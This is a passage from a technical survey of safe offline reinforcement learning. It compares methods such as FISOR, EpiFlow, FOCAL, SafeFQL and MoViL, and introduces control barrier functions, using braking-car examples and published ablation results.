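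For random transitions, RESPO also replaces the switch between objectives with a weighting of reward and cost, based on the probability that the safest policy violates the constraint. A state with an unavoidable 10% risk then gets mostly the reward objective. This avoids classifying every state of a noisy system as infeasible, but it brings back the trade-off between reward and safety that separating the objectives had removed.

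### FISOR's test of the infeasible branch

With an exact region and no disturbances, a policy that starts inside the region never leaves it, and the infeasible objective would hardly matter. In practice, errors in the learned boundary and in the policy let the system slip out. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting the training weight to zero in all infeasible states. The table gives normalized costs, with plain imitation of the log from the same paper for comparison:

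| Task | FISOR | No training in infeasible states | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 4.61 | 6.19 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 6.53 | 4.47 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.97 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 3.89 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 4.00 | 1.54 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 5.46 | 3.30 |

Removing the infeasible branch raises the cost on CarGoal2 from about 3 to about 55 per episode, against a limit of 10. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't learn to recover without this branch.

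The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. A weight of zero removes the safety objective in infeasible states, but it also removes every training example from those states, including examples of ordinary driving. When the system enters such a state, the network has to extrapolate from feasible states. On three of the six tasks, the result was worse than plain imitation, which has no safety objective in any state, so the missing data probably explains much of the drop in performance.

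A better control would give every logged action in an infeasible state a weight of 1, so that the policy imitates the logged actions there without preferring safer ones. Comparing this version with FISOR would measure the effect of FISOR's objective for infeasible states. Given the tie derived above, the difference would probably be small for states already in violation. Any benefit would have to come mainly from safe but infeasible states, where some actions delay the violation, and from feasible states that the network misclassifies as infeasible.

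### The same split in online training

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, September 2026) applies the split to online learning with a diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Training steers this process toward higher reward among the actions with $Q_h \le 0$ in feasible states, and toward lower $Q_h$ in infeasible states. A diffusion policy suits the split because the safe actions may form separate groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, and a policy that averaged the two would drive into the obstacle.

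On a Safety-Gymnasium task that limits a simulated cheetah's speed, the method averaged a cost of 0.0 and a reward of 2,754 over five training runs. An off-policy version of RCRL averaged a reward of 5,014 but a cost of 391.7, because two of its five runs violated the limit at almost every step. On a similar swimming task, the method's cost was 0.5 and RCRL's was 14.5. The method's advantage was less clear on a quadrotor task whose target path kept approaching the constraint boundary. The method tracked the path best but classified the fewest starting states as safe, and RESPO's safe classifications were more often correct.

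Li and colleagues state that the infeasible branch is "not a recovery guarantee". They also show that if none of the critic's $Q_h$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$, replacing the cutoff of 0 with $-\varepsilon$ ensures that the policy never pursues reward in an infeasible state or with an unsafe action. Their experiments keep the cutoff at 0, and they acknowledge that a bound on the error is hard to establish.

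The same margin would work offline, but with binary labels it may reject feasible states unless the estimation error is small. A feasible state with an exact value of −1 may have an estimate as high as $-1 + \varepsilon$, so it is certain to pass the stricter cutoff only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.5, about 2% of the range from −1 to 25.

### Adding a goal to the safety value

A safety value says nothing about finishing a task, and a parked car satisfies it perfectly. One way to include the task is to make arrival part of the requirement. Let $g(s)$ be at most 0 when the state is in a target set and positive otherwise. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, work with the reach-avoid value

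$$V_{g,h}(s) = \min_\pi \min_{T \ge 0} \max\Big\{g(s_T),\ \max_{t \le T} h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

It is at most 0 exactly when some policy can reach the target without a violation on the way. For deterministic transitions, it satisfies

$$V_{g,h}(s) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \min\{g(s), \min_a V_{g,h}(s')\}\big\}.$$

The reach-avoid objective does not add up rewards over time, so no amount of progress toward the target can offset a positive $h$. With summed reward, a large reward can compensate for a violation unless the designer sets the penalty correctly. Hsu and colleagues tested this on a simulated particle that drifts upward and must steer sideways past obstacles into a target. Summed reward worked only with a suitable collision penalty. In a layout with two thin obstacles, summed reward failed in the area below them, while the reach-avoid version was correct almost everywhere.

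Discounting affects the plain safety value and the reach-avoid value differently. It makes an infeasible state look safer than it is under the plain safety value, because it averages in the current $h$. For the reach-avoid value, Hsu and colleagues average in $\max\{g(s), h(s)\}$, which is positive until the system reaches the target, so stopping early counts as failure. They prove that the discounted reach-avoid set always lies inside the true one, but this guarantee holds only for exact solutions. On a lunar lander task, their trained network had a 20% rate of false successes, where it predicted success but the learned policy failed.

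The constraint also applies only until the system reaches the target. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, a finish line 10 m ahead is a reachable target, so the reach-avoid value can be negative even though the car then hits the wall. To keep the hard constraint, the designer has to choose a target from which the system can stay safe forever. If the target is to be stopped in front of the wall, the states with $V_{g,h} \le 0$ are again those with $v^2 \le 10d$.

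The reach-avoid value doesn't rank successful policies by time or energy used. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) points out that any policy with a value of at most 0 already solves the problem, so lowering it further achieves nothing useful. Its method adds a remaining cost budget $z$ to the state, counts arrival as success only if the budget isn't overspent, and searches for the smallest starting budget that still succeeds. In simulation, this cut total cost by up to 57% compared with existing methods, with similar rates of reaching the goal. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the problem to random transitions, although its practical algorithm doesn't enforce the reach-avoid condition at every iteration.

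### EpiFlow

In offline RL, a similar variable can replace the switch between objectives. This is useful because FISOR's reward critic ignores the constraint. Suppose a robot comes to a fork. A goal worth 10 lies to the left, behind a hazard that some logged trajectories crossed, and a goal worth 6 lies to the right, with a clear path. The left corridor is feasible, since the robot can stop before the hazard. FISOR's reward critic values left at 10 and right at 6, so the policy turns left, stops at the hazard and earns nothing. Every action was safe, but the policy turned left for a reward that the robot could reach only by violating the constraint.

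Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, avoid this by asking whether a policy can achieve a given return $z$ without ever violating the constraint. They call $z$ the epigraph variable, after the term for the set of points on or above a function's graph. With the sign of $h$ used here, their value is

$$W(s,z) = \min_\pi \max\Big\{z - \sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t r(s_t),\ \max_{t\ge0}\gamma^t h(s_t)\Big\}.$$

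$W(s,z)$ is at most 0 only if some policy earns at least $z$ and stays safe. The best safe return from $s$ is then $z^*(s)$, the largest $z$ for which $W(s,z) \le 0$. At the fork, a target of 10 requires crossing the hazard, which makes $W$ positive, so $z^* = 6$ and the robot turns right.

After each step, the target changes to what remains to be earned:

$$z' = \frac{z - r(s)}{\gamma}, \qquad W(s,z) = \max\big\{h(s),\ \gamma \min_a W(s',z')\big\}.$$

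For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a target of 10 and a reward of 1, the remaining target is $(10-1)/0.9 = 10$, which is the discounted return of a policy that earns 1 per step forever.

**The collapse.** Reward appears in this recursion only through $z'$. A function that ignores $z$ and equals the discounted safety value satisfies the recursion too, and Tayal and colleagues found that networks drift toward it. Following the recursion for $n$ steps shows why. The initial guess $W_0$ enters the result as $\gamma^n W_0(s_n, z_n)$. If the guess is bounded, this term vanishes as $n$ grows and takes all the information about reward with it. If the guess instead grows in proportion to $z$, as $W_0 = z$ does, the term becomes

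$$\gamma^n z_n = z - \sum_{t<n}\gamma^t r(s_t),$$

which is exactly the comparison between target and return that $W$ needs. The collapse is therefore a property of the recursion itself, and a bigger network wouldn't prevent it.

EpiFlow prevents it with a bound. No policy can earn more than the best unconstrained return $V_r(s)$ or be safer than the safest policy, so

$$W(s,z) \ge \max\{z - V_r(s),\ V_h(s)\},$$

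where $V_h$ is here the safety value computed with the factor $\gamma^t$ on $h$. Training penalizes the network whenever it falls below this bound, which forces it to respond to $z$. Without the penalty, the learned values on a boat-navigation task looked nearly the same for every $z$. With a weak penalty, the return targets were too high, and with a strong one the feasible region shrank. An engineer can run the same check on a log by plotting $W$ at several values of $z$.

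With $V_r = 10$, the bound alone allows a target of 8 at the fork, although the best safe return is 6. Only the recursion can rule that target out, by carrying the violation back from the hazard. The discounting also removes the safety margin, as it does in El-Hajj and colleagues' operator, so the exact $W$ is 0 for every achievable target and only slightly positive just above $z^*$. The search for $z^*$ then depends on the network distinguishing 0 from very small positive values.

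The policy chooses actions that minimize the action version of $W$ at $z^*(s)$ while staying close to the logged data. If no target is achievable, $z^*$ falls back to the lowest value used in training. That target is easy to meet, so the safety term dominates and the policy's objective becomes limiting the violation. A single value function covers both feasible and infeasible states, although in a state already at its worst violation it ties the same actions as $Q_h$ does.

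**Results.** Tayal and colleagues tested 500 safe starting states per task and averaged over five training runs. To separate the effect of the new value from that of the way EpiFlow extracts its policy, they also combined FISOR's safety value with their own extraction method. Compared with this hybrid, EpiFlow had a higher return on seven of nine tasks and the same on the other two, and a lower cost on seven. Three of the nine show the pattern:

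| Task | EpiFlow, return / cost | Hybrid, return / cost | FISOR, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat navigation | 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.86 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.84 / 0.00 | 0.77 / 0.00 |
| CarButton1 | −0.14 / 0.07 | −0.23 / 0.33 | −0.27 / 0.44 |

This is good evidence that the value itself helps. The comparison with FISOR as a whole is less certain, because FISOR scored lower in these runs than in its own paper. On the velocity-limited Ant task, Tayal and colleagues report returns of 0.65 for FISOR and 0.81 for EpiFlow, while Zheng and colleagues had reported 0.89 for FISOR, all with no cost. On CarGoal1, EpiFlow and FISOR both had a return of only 0.02 in these runs, but FISOR's own paper reports 0.49, with a much higher cost. Differences in starting states may explain some of the gap between the two papers' FISOR results.

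On the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, EpiFlow had no observed violations and the highest return among the methods that had none. C2IQL, a soft-constraint method, earned higher returns on some tasks but incurred small costs. On DroneRun, it reached a return of 0.64 with a normalized cost of 0.09, while EpiFlow reached 0.43 with zero cost. EpiFlow's result is better under a hard constraint. However, the method assumes deterministic transitions, and it still incurs small costs on tasks such as Hopper and CarButton1. Tayal and colleagues attribute these to sparse data near the constraint boundary, where an error in $W$ can make $z^*$ slightly too high.

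## Extracting a policy from the learned values

The critics $Q_r$ and $Q_h$ score actions but don't generate them. If a controller searched every braking force and steering angle for the best score, it would find unlogged actions that the critics overrate. The controller therefore needs a policy network that generates actions like those in the log and favors the ones that score well.

### The closed-form policy

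FISOR's objective has an exact solution at each state. To keep the policy near the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$, Zheng and colleagues limit the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_\beta)$ over the policy's own actions. In a feasible state, let $\mu$ be the multiplier for that limit and $\nu$ the one that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For each action with $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

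$$A_r(s,a) - \mu\Big(\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)} + 1\Big) - \nu = 0,$$

so $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_\beta \exp(A_r/\mu)$. Actions with $Q_h > 0$ get no probability. The same steps with $-A_h$ in place of $A_r$ give the policy for infeasible states. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for the two values of $1/\mu$, the result is

$$\pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_\beta(a|s)\,w(s,a), \qquad w(s,a) = \begin{cases} \exp(\alpha_1 A_r(s,a))\;\mathbb{1}(Q_h(s,a) \le 0) & \text{if } V_h(s) \le 0,\\ \exp(-\alpha_2 A_h(s,a)) & \text{if } V_h(s) > 0. \end{cases}$$

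Because $\pi_\beta$ is a factor in the policy, any action outside the support of $\pi_\beta$ has zero probability, however well the critics score it. Larger values of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ move the policy further from the logged behavior.

Suppose the braking car travels at 20 m/s and the log contains three actions for the next 0.1 s: coasting, braking at half strength and braking fully. The table uses signed distance for $h$, made-up reward advantages, and FISOR's settings of $\alpha_1 = 3$ and $\alpha_2 = 5$:

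| Action | Share of log | $A_r$ at 41.5 m | $Q_h$ at 41.5 m | Policy at 41.5 m | $Q_h$ at 30 m | Policy at 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 50% | 0.4 | +0.5 | 0% | 12 | 0.01% |
| Brake at half strength | 30% | 0.1 | −0.5 | 90% | 11 | 1% |
| Brake fully | 20% | −0.5 | −1.5 | 10% | 10 | 99% |

At 41.5 m, coasting has the highest reward but leads to an infeasible state, so the policy mostly brakes at half strength. Without the condition on $Q_h$, it would coast 79% of the time. At 30 m, the policy brakes fully almost every time.

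The result at 30 m depends on the units of $h$. If $h$ were in centimeters, every $A_h$ would be 100 times larger, and the policy would almost always choose the safest action. With FISOR's binary labels, all three actions have the same value, because each leads to contact by the 20th step. The policy would then brake fully only 20% of the time, as the drivers did.

FISOR also caps the weights, at 100 in feasible states and 150 in infeasible ones. In the earlier example of a bend that 30% of drivers missed, the expectile's bias wrongly marks the approach as infeasible, with $V_h \approx 0.17$. The safe actions there have $A_h = -1.17$ and reach the cap, while the violating ones have almost zero weight. The policy therefore still takes the bend safely, but it ignores reward there, which lowers its performance.

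### Weighting a diffusion model

The formula describes a distribution, and a network must still learn to sample from it. The simplest way is weighted behavior cloning, in which the network imitates the logged actions, counting an action with weight 3 as three copies. When the weight is the exponential of an advantage, this method is called advantage-weighted regression.

FISOR does this with a diffusion model. Training takes a logged action $a$, mixes it with random noise $z$ to get $a_k = m_k a + \sigma_k z$, and has the network $z_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture, the state and the noise level $k$. At run time, the controller removes the predicted noise in five steps. The only change to the standard loss is the weight:

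$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{k,\,z,\,(s,a)}\Big[\,w(s,a)\,\big\|z - z_\theta(a_k, s, k)\big\|^2\Big].$$

This is enough because, at any one state, averaging a quantity over logged actions with weight $w$ is the same as averaging it over actions drawn from $\pi^*$, apart from a constant:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[w(s,a)\,\ell(a)] = Z(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*}[\ell(a)], \qquad Z(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\beta}[w(s,a)].$$

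The network that minimizes the weighted loss is therefore the one that ordinary training would produce on a log of $\pi^*$ itself.

The usual alternative, classifier guidance, trains the diffusion model on the logged data without weights and then uses a second network to guide sampling. That network must score noisy actions at every noise level, and Zheng and colleagues consider it hard to train and prone to large errors. Others had already used the weighted loss, but had not proved that the trained model samples from the right distribution.

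The proof assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit every state separately. A real network has to trade off accuracy between states, so $Z(s)$ matters. $Z(s)$ is about 0.45 for the car at 41.5 m and about 105 for the bend, so a transition at the bend influences training over 200 times as much on average. Also, a weight of zero only removes an action from the training data, and the network can still generate a similar action by interpolation.

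### Choosing among 16 candidates

FISOR therefore adds a step at run time. It draws 16 actions from the diffusion model and executes the one with the lowest $Q_h$.

This selection rule can make the policy much more cautious. In the example at 41.5 m, the closed-form policy brakes fully 10% of the time. The rule selects full braking whenever it appears among the 16 draws, so the controller brakes fully with probability $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. Reward affects which actions the model proposes but not the final choice among them, which probably accounts for some of FISOR's low returns. On the CarPush1 task, Zheng and colleagues found that more candidates made the policy more conservative without much effect on whether it met the cost limit.

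With binary labels, the exact $Q_h$ of every safe action is −1, so the choice among safe candidates depends on network error. The lowest of 16 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.8 standard deviations below zero, so the $Q_h$ values monitored for executed actions will be too optimistic.

FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, has a better rule. It also decodes 16 candidates, but it keeps those with $Q_h \le 0$ and executes the one with the highest $Q_r$. If none passes, it executes the candidate with the lowest $Q_h$. Under this rule, the agent in the example would almost always brake at half strength.

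### The Gaussian ablation

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the diffusion model was necessary by replacing it with a Gaussian policy, which outputs a single average action with some spread around it. The table gives normalized costs:

| Task | Diffusion | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| CarPush1 | 0.28 | 1.21 |
| CarPush2 | 0.89 | 4.45 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.83 | 2.71 |
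| CarGoal2 | 0.33 | 2.82 |

The Gaussian version broke the limit on five of the six tasks, and on CarPush2 and CarGoal1 it did worse than plain imitation of the log. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian can't fit the data well on either side of the boundary. This is consistent with the earlier point about averaging the left and right routes around an obstacle.

These are all navigation tasks with scattered hazards, the setting where a single average action is most likely to be dangerous. The result may not hold for tasks where the good trajectories are all similar.

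### FOCAL and the slope of the critic

FOCAL replaces the diffusion model with a conditional variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns a logged action and its state into a short random code $z$, and a decoder turns the code and the state back into an action $\hat a$. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so at run time the controller can draw a code from that distribution and decode it in a single pass.

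It also drops the exponential weights. For each transition, the decoder minimizes

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a) \ \text{ (feasible)}, \qquad \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a) \ \text{ (infeasible)}.$$

Setting the derivative of the feasible loss to zero gives $\hat a = a + \tfrac{\lambda_r}{2}\nabla_a Q_r(s, \hat a)$, so the target is the logged action plus a step in the direction that raises the estimated reward. For the infeasible loss, the step is in the direction that lowers $Q_h$.

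The two approaches differ most when the best action isn't in the log. If no driver braked harder than 3 m/s², exact weighted cloning can make braking at 3 m/s² more frequent but can't produce harder braking. FOCAL's target can exceed 3 m/s² if the critic's slope points toward harder braking. That would be right in this example, but the slope just outside the data is an extrapolation. Keswani and colleagues bound how far the target can move from the logged action. In a feasible state, the same bound lets the target's $Q_h$ rise above 0 by an amount that grows with $\lambda_r$, so the reward step can cross the $Q_h = 0$ boundary even when the logged action didn't. The bound also covers only the training target, not the actions the decoder produces at run time.

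**Do exponential weights amplify error?** The case for giving them up is that the critic's error ends up in the exponent. An error $\epsilon$ in the advantage multiplies the weight by $e^{\alpha\epsilon}$. If $\epsilon$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, this factor has

$$\text{mean } e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{variance } e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2}\big(e^{\alpha^2\sigma^2} - 1\big).$$

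With $\alpha = 3$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the factor averages 3.1 with a standard deviation of 9. With $\sigma = 1$, it averages 90 with a standard deviation of about 8,100. A few transitions with overrated actions can then dominate training. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of FOCAL's update is at most proportional to the variance of the critic's error. Doubling the standard deviation of the error therefore only doubles the bound on the standard deviation of the update.

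The contrast is smaller in practice than the theorem suggests. The theorem analyzes uncapped weights, but FISOR caps them and so treats all actions above the cap as equally good. An error that affects every action in a state equally also cancels out of $\pi^*$ and changes only how much that state counts in training. FOCAL depends on the critic's slope, which can be badly wrong even when the critic's values are nearly right. For example, a sine-wave error in the critic with amplitude 0.1 and a period of 0.1 units of action has slopes of up to 6.3. The proportionality constant in FOCAL's bound reflects this sensitivity, because it grows without limit as the decoder's random spread shrinks.

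The experimental evidence is limited too. Keswani and colleagues put capped exponential weights into FOCAL and left everything else unchanged. On two tasks, AntVelocity and DroneCircle, the cost fluctuated more during training and exceeded the limit several times, whereas the original FOCAL's cost stayed below it. But FISOR uses the same capped weights and finished with zero cost on both tasks, so the weights may be a problem mainly when combined with the autoencoder.

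**The sampling scale.** FOCAL also changes how widely it samples codes, depending on the state. It draws them with standard deviation

$$\sigma_z(s) = \min\{1, \max\{0.1, -V_h(s)\}\},$$

which is 1 when $V_h = -1$ and falls to 0.1 at the boundary and beyond. Near the boundary, the decoder therefore produces only the most typical actions. The table shows normalized costs on the two tasks where the scale mattered most:

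| Task | Scale 1.0 | Scale 0.5 | Scale 0.1 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.43 | 0.80 |
| DroneRun | 0.80 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 0.58 |

Adaptive sampling was safest on both, but narrower sampling was not always safer. Among the fixed scales, the narrowest had the highest cost on DroneRun, probably because the filter had to choose from 16 nearly identical candidates. The formula assumes binary labels, so a designer using a signed distance would have to rescale $V_h$ first.

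Keswani and colleagues timed 1,000 steps of a simulated walking task, including the simulation itself. FOCAL took 1.43 seconds and FISOR took about 18. At 18 milliseconds per step, FISOR is too slow to act 100 times a second on that hardware, while FOCAL is fast enough. Using five denoising passes instead of one would explain only about a fivefold difference if the networks were the same size, so some of the roughly 13-fold gap probably comes from the software.

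Neither method is better on every task. On CarGoal1, FOCAL had a return of 0.61 versus FISOR's 0.49, at about the same cost. On the nine driving tasks, FOCAL's average return was no higher than FISOR's, and its average cost was nearly three times as high, though still within the limit.

### Safe Flow Q-Learning

Another approach is to train a slow, expressive policy and then compress it into one that produces an action in a single network pass. *Safe Flow Q-Learning* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) starts with flow matching, as does EpiFlow (*Epigraph-Guided Flow Matching for Safe and Performant Offline Reinforcement Learning*). A network learns a velocity for every point between noise and action, and following that velocity from a random starting point leads to an action. Unlike diffusion in its usual form, only the starting point is random, so each starting point always leads to the same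 action.

SafeFQL trains this flow to imitate the logged data without weighting the samples. It then trains a second network, the actor, to jump from the same starting point to the flow's final action in one step. The actor's objective also uses the critics and depends on whether the state is feasible. Optimizing a diffusion or flow policy directly takes a lot of computation because gradients must pass back through the whole sequence of steps, which the one-step actor avoids. Tayal and colleagues argue that a policy trained this way doesn't need candidate selection, which they see as a patch for the weaknesses of advantage-weighted regression. On a boat-navigation task and the velocity-limited robot tasks, they report matching or higher returns and fewer violations than earlier methods. They also report much lower latency than diffusion policies, though training takes somewhat longer.

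SafeFQL corrects for errors in the critic with conformal prediction, which measures a model's errors on held-out cases and moves the threshold far enough to cover, say, 95% of them. A new case then falls within the threshold with at least about that probability, if it comes from the same distribution as the held-out cases. A controller that visits different states from those in the calibration set breaks this condition. Even when the condition holds, 95% coverage is a probabilistic guarantee, not a hard constraint.

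The correction is also hard to reconcile with SafeFQL's safety critic, which uses the target $\max\{h(s), \gamma V_h(s')\}$. As with the operator of El-Hajj and colleagues, the exact infinite-horizon value of every feasible state is 0. With an exact critic, any cutoff below 0 would reject the whole feasible region, so a stricter threshold works only because the fitted network isn't exact.

### Latent safety constraints

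Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build caution into the autoencoder. LSPC, their method, first trains the autoencoder on the log with exponential weights that favor low expected cost, so that codes near zero decode to typical low-cost actions. It then freezes the decoder and trains another network to pick the code with the highest reward, while a squashing function keeps each number in the code between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. An engineer can make the policy more cautious by lowering $\epsilon$, which is a more direct adjustment than any available in FISOR.

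However, a code near zero only means that the action was common among low-cost actions, and LSPC never checks whether a particular action is safe. Its critic estimates expected cost, so LSPC has no feasible region either. Koirala and colleagues report a normalized cost below 1 on all 28 of their tasks, using the benchmark's looser limits. When Keswani and colleagues ran LSPC with the stricter limits of 10 and 5, it exceeded them on 11 of 26 tasks.

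### Gaussian cloning with a safety check

Wang and Zhang's method, MoViL, uses the kind of policy that failed in FISOR's ablation. It takes the logged trajectories with a total cost of at most 10, keeps the 20% with the highest return, and fits a Gaussian policy to them by plain imitation, without a critic.

Safety comes from a check at run time:

1. The controller computes the Gaussian's average action.
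2. Two networks estimate the probability that this action leads, without a violation, into the learned safe set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, the controller executes the action.
3. Otherwise, the controller considers ten candidates, the average action and nine fixed random variations of it, and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

The backup action doesn't have to pass the check, and the rule can even return the action that just failed. The cost critic that ranks the candidates also gives little weight to distant violations. Its discount factor is 0.95, so a violation 20 steps away has a weight of 0.36 and one 100 steps away less than 0.01. It predicts what happens if the behavior policy, rather than the safest policy, takes over afterwards. A simple improvement would be to look first for candidates that pass the check, as FOCAL does.

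Wang and Zhang compared the full controller with two simpler versions on eight robot tasks. Executing the Gaussian's average action every time gave the highest return, but the average cost came close to the limit of 10 per episode. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost reduced the cost but also substantially reduced the return. The full controller had the lowest cost, about 0.4 per episode. Its cost was lower even than that of the version that always minimized predicted cost, so letting the cost critic override actions that were already safe seems to increase the cost.

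### Does the policy or the check do the work?

In MoViL, the check clearly does most to keep the cost down, since the same Gaussian policy without it comes close to the cost limit. FOCAL's results suggest that it relies less on filtering. With a single candidate, and so nothing to filter, it stayed within the limit on all five tasks that Keswani and colleagues tested and had no cost at all on three of them. On the Hopper task, going from 1 candidate to 16 lowered the normalized cost from 0.40 to 0, but much of the benefit was a higher return, which rose from 0.50 to 0.83.

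MoViL's success doesn't contradict FISOR's Gaussian ablation, because the two Gaussians imitate different data and were tested on different tasks. FISOR's has to fit weighted actions from the whole log, while MoViL's fits only the best fifth of the low-cost trajectories, which are more likely to resemble one another. Wang and Zhang tested MoViL on running, circling and driving, not on the navigation tasks where FISOR's Gaussian failed. Running MoViL's controller on CarPush2 and CarGoal2 would settle whether a Gaussian trained on its filtered data can handle those tasks.

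A safety check can only select from the actions that the policy proposes. If 20% of the proposals in a state are safe, 16 independent candidates include at least one safe action 97% of the time. If only 5% are safe, this falls to 56%. If all the proposals are nearly the same and lead into an obstacle, sampling more of them won't help.

The check also depends on the critic's accuracy. Keswani and colleagues examined the steps that preceded violations in FOCAL's test episodes. On the three tasks with violations, the critic had classified between 12.5% and 25.7% of the actions at those steps as feasible. Later mistakes by the policy caused some of these violations, so the critic wasn't always wrong to classify the earlier actions as feasible. Still, a filter that passes even an eighth of dangerous actions can't enforce a hard constraint if the policy proposes them often.

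### Which method to use

Gaussian cloning with a check is the best starting point because it is the simplest controller to build and an engineer can test the policy and the check separately. The method requires enough good trajectories that all solve the task in roughly the same way. MoViL's cost limit of 10 for the training trajectories is too loose for a hard constraint, but a limit of zero may leave very little data. Keswani and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of trajectories had zero cost in the logs for three velocity-limited robots.

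If the log shows several different ways around a hazard, the policy needs to be more expressive. FISOR's diffusion model is the safer choice when the controller has at least 20 milliseconds per step and the logged actions are already good enough, because its training never uses the critics to score unlogged actions. FOCAL or SafeFQL suits faster control, or logs with mostly mediocre actions that small changes would improve. With either method, the designer should keep the reward step small and check how often the decoded actions have $Q_h > 0$ in states that the critic classifies as feasible.

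Whatever the policy, it should select actions by FOCAL's rule, which picks the candidate with the highest $Q_r$ among those that pass the safety check. Always picking the action with the lowest $Q_h$ gives up reward in states where safety isn't at risk. LSPC suits a cost budget better than a hard constraint, unless the designer adds a check on each action.

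## Learning control barrier functions from logged trajectories

A controller that picks the best of 16 sampled actions has no safe choice when all 16 are unsafe. A controller with a control barrier function can instead compute a correction to the proposed action directly. The barrier $B$ is a function of the state that is non-negative on a safe set. The controller keeps the system inside this set by limiting how fast $B$ may fall.

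### The rate condition

The method comes from control theory, which describes the system in continuous time:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s) + g(s)\,a.$$

Here $f$ is the change that occurs without any action, and $g$ describes the effect of the action. Such a system is control-affine, meaning that the action enters linearly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, require that at every state in the safe set, some permitted action satisfies

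$$\nabla B(s)\cdot\big(f(s)+g(s)a\big) \ \ge\ -\kappa B(s).$$

The left side is the rate at which $B$ changes. The rate constant $\kappa$ is positive, and the theory also allows other increasing functions of $B$ in place of $\kappa B$. A controller that always meets this condition keeps $B(t) \ge B(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, so $B$ never reaches zero if it starts positive. On the boundary, where $B = 0$, the condition does not allow $B$ to decrease.

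For the braking car, take $B = 10d - v^2$, which is non-negative exactly on the feasible region. If the car brakes at $u$, then $d$ falls at rate $v$ and $v$ falls at rate $u$, so $B$ changes at rate $2vu - 10v$. With $\kappa = 1$ per second, the rate condition becomes

$$u \ \ge\ 5 - \frac{10d - v^2}{2v}.$$

| Distance at 20 m/s | $B$ | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | 300 | −2.5 m/s² (the car may still accelerate) |
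| 60 m | 200 | 0 |
| 50 m | 100 | 2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | −100 | 7.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

Older versions of the condition did not let $B$ fall anywhere. For this car, that would mean full braking from any distance.

### The filter program

The controller combines the barrier with any existing policy. If the policy proposes $a_\pi$, the controller solves

$$\min_a \ \|a - a_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to the rate condition and the actuator limits.}$$

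This is a quadratic program because the objective is quadratic and the rate condition is linear in $a$. At 50 m, the filter raises proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves proposed braking of 3 m/s² unchanged. Such programs are fast to solve. Ames and colleagues cite related controllers that ran 200 to 1,000 times per second on a walking robot and on scale cars.

A larger $\kappa$ makes the filter intervene later. At 20 m/s, it stops the car from coasting closer than 60 m when $\kappa = 1$ and 42 m when $\kappa = 10$. The theory assumes continuous control, but a controller that acts every 0.1 s lets the car coast 2 m between decisions. With $\kappa = 20$, the filter permits coasting at 41 m, so the car can reach 39 m before the next decision. As a rule of thumb, $\kappa$ should stay well below 1 divided by the step length.

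### Barriers that ignore the actuators

The obvious barrier, $B = -h = d$, doesn't work for the car because $\dot B = -v$ doesn't depend on braking. At 20 m/s and $\kappa = 1$, the filter would permit every action until the car is 20 m from the wall, and then permit none.

A barrier that depends on braking can still require more braking than the limits allow. In a cruise-control simulation, Ames and colleagues first used a barrier that kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The filter kept that gap but exceeded the acceleration limits. They then derived barriers that account for the force limits. Their lane-keeping barrier has the same form as $10d - v^2$, since it subtracts the distance needed to stop a sideways drift from the distance left to the edge.

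Applying the 1.8-second rule to the wall gives $B = d - 1.8v$. At 15 m/s, the boundary is at 27 m, where the filter requires braking of 8.3 m/s². The car cannot brake that hard, so the program has no solution, even though the state is feasible because the car needs only 22.5 m to stop. At 20 m/s, the boundary is at 36 m, where a crash is already certain.

For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that certify that a solution exists throughout a region. These tests don't cover a neural-network barrier on a nonlinear system.

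### Learning from safe demonstrations

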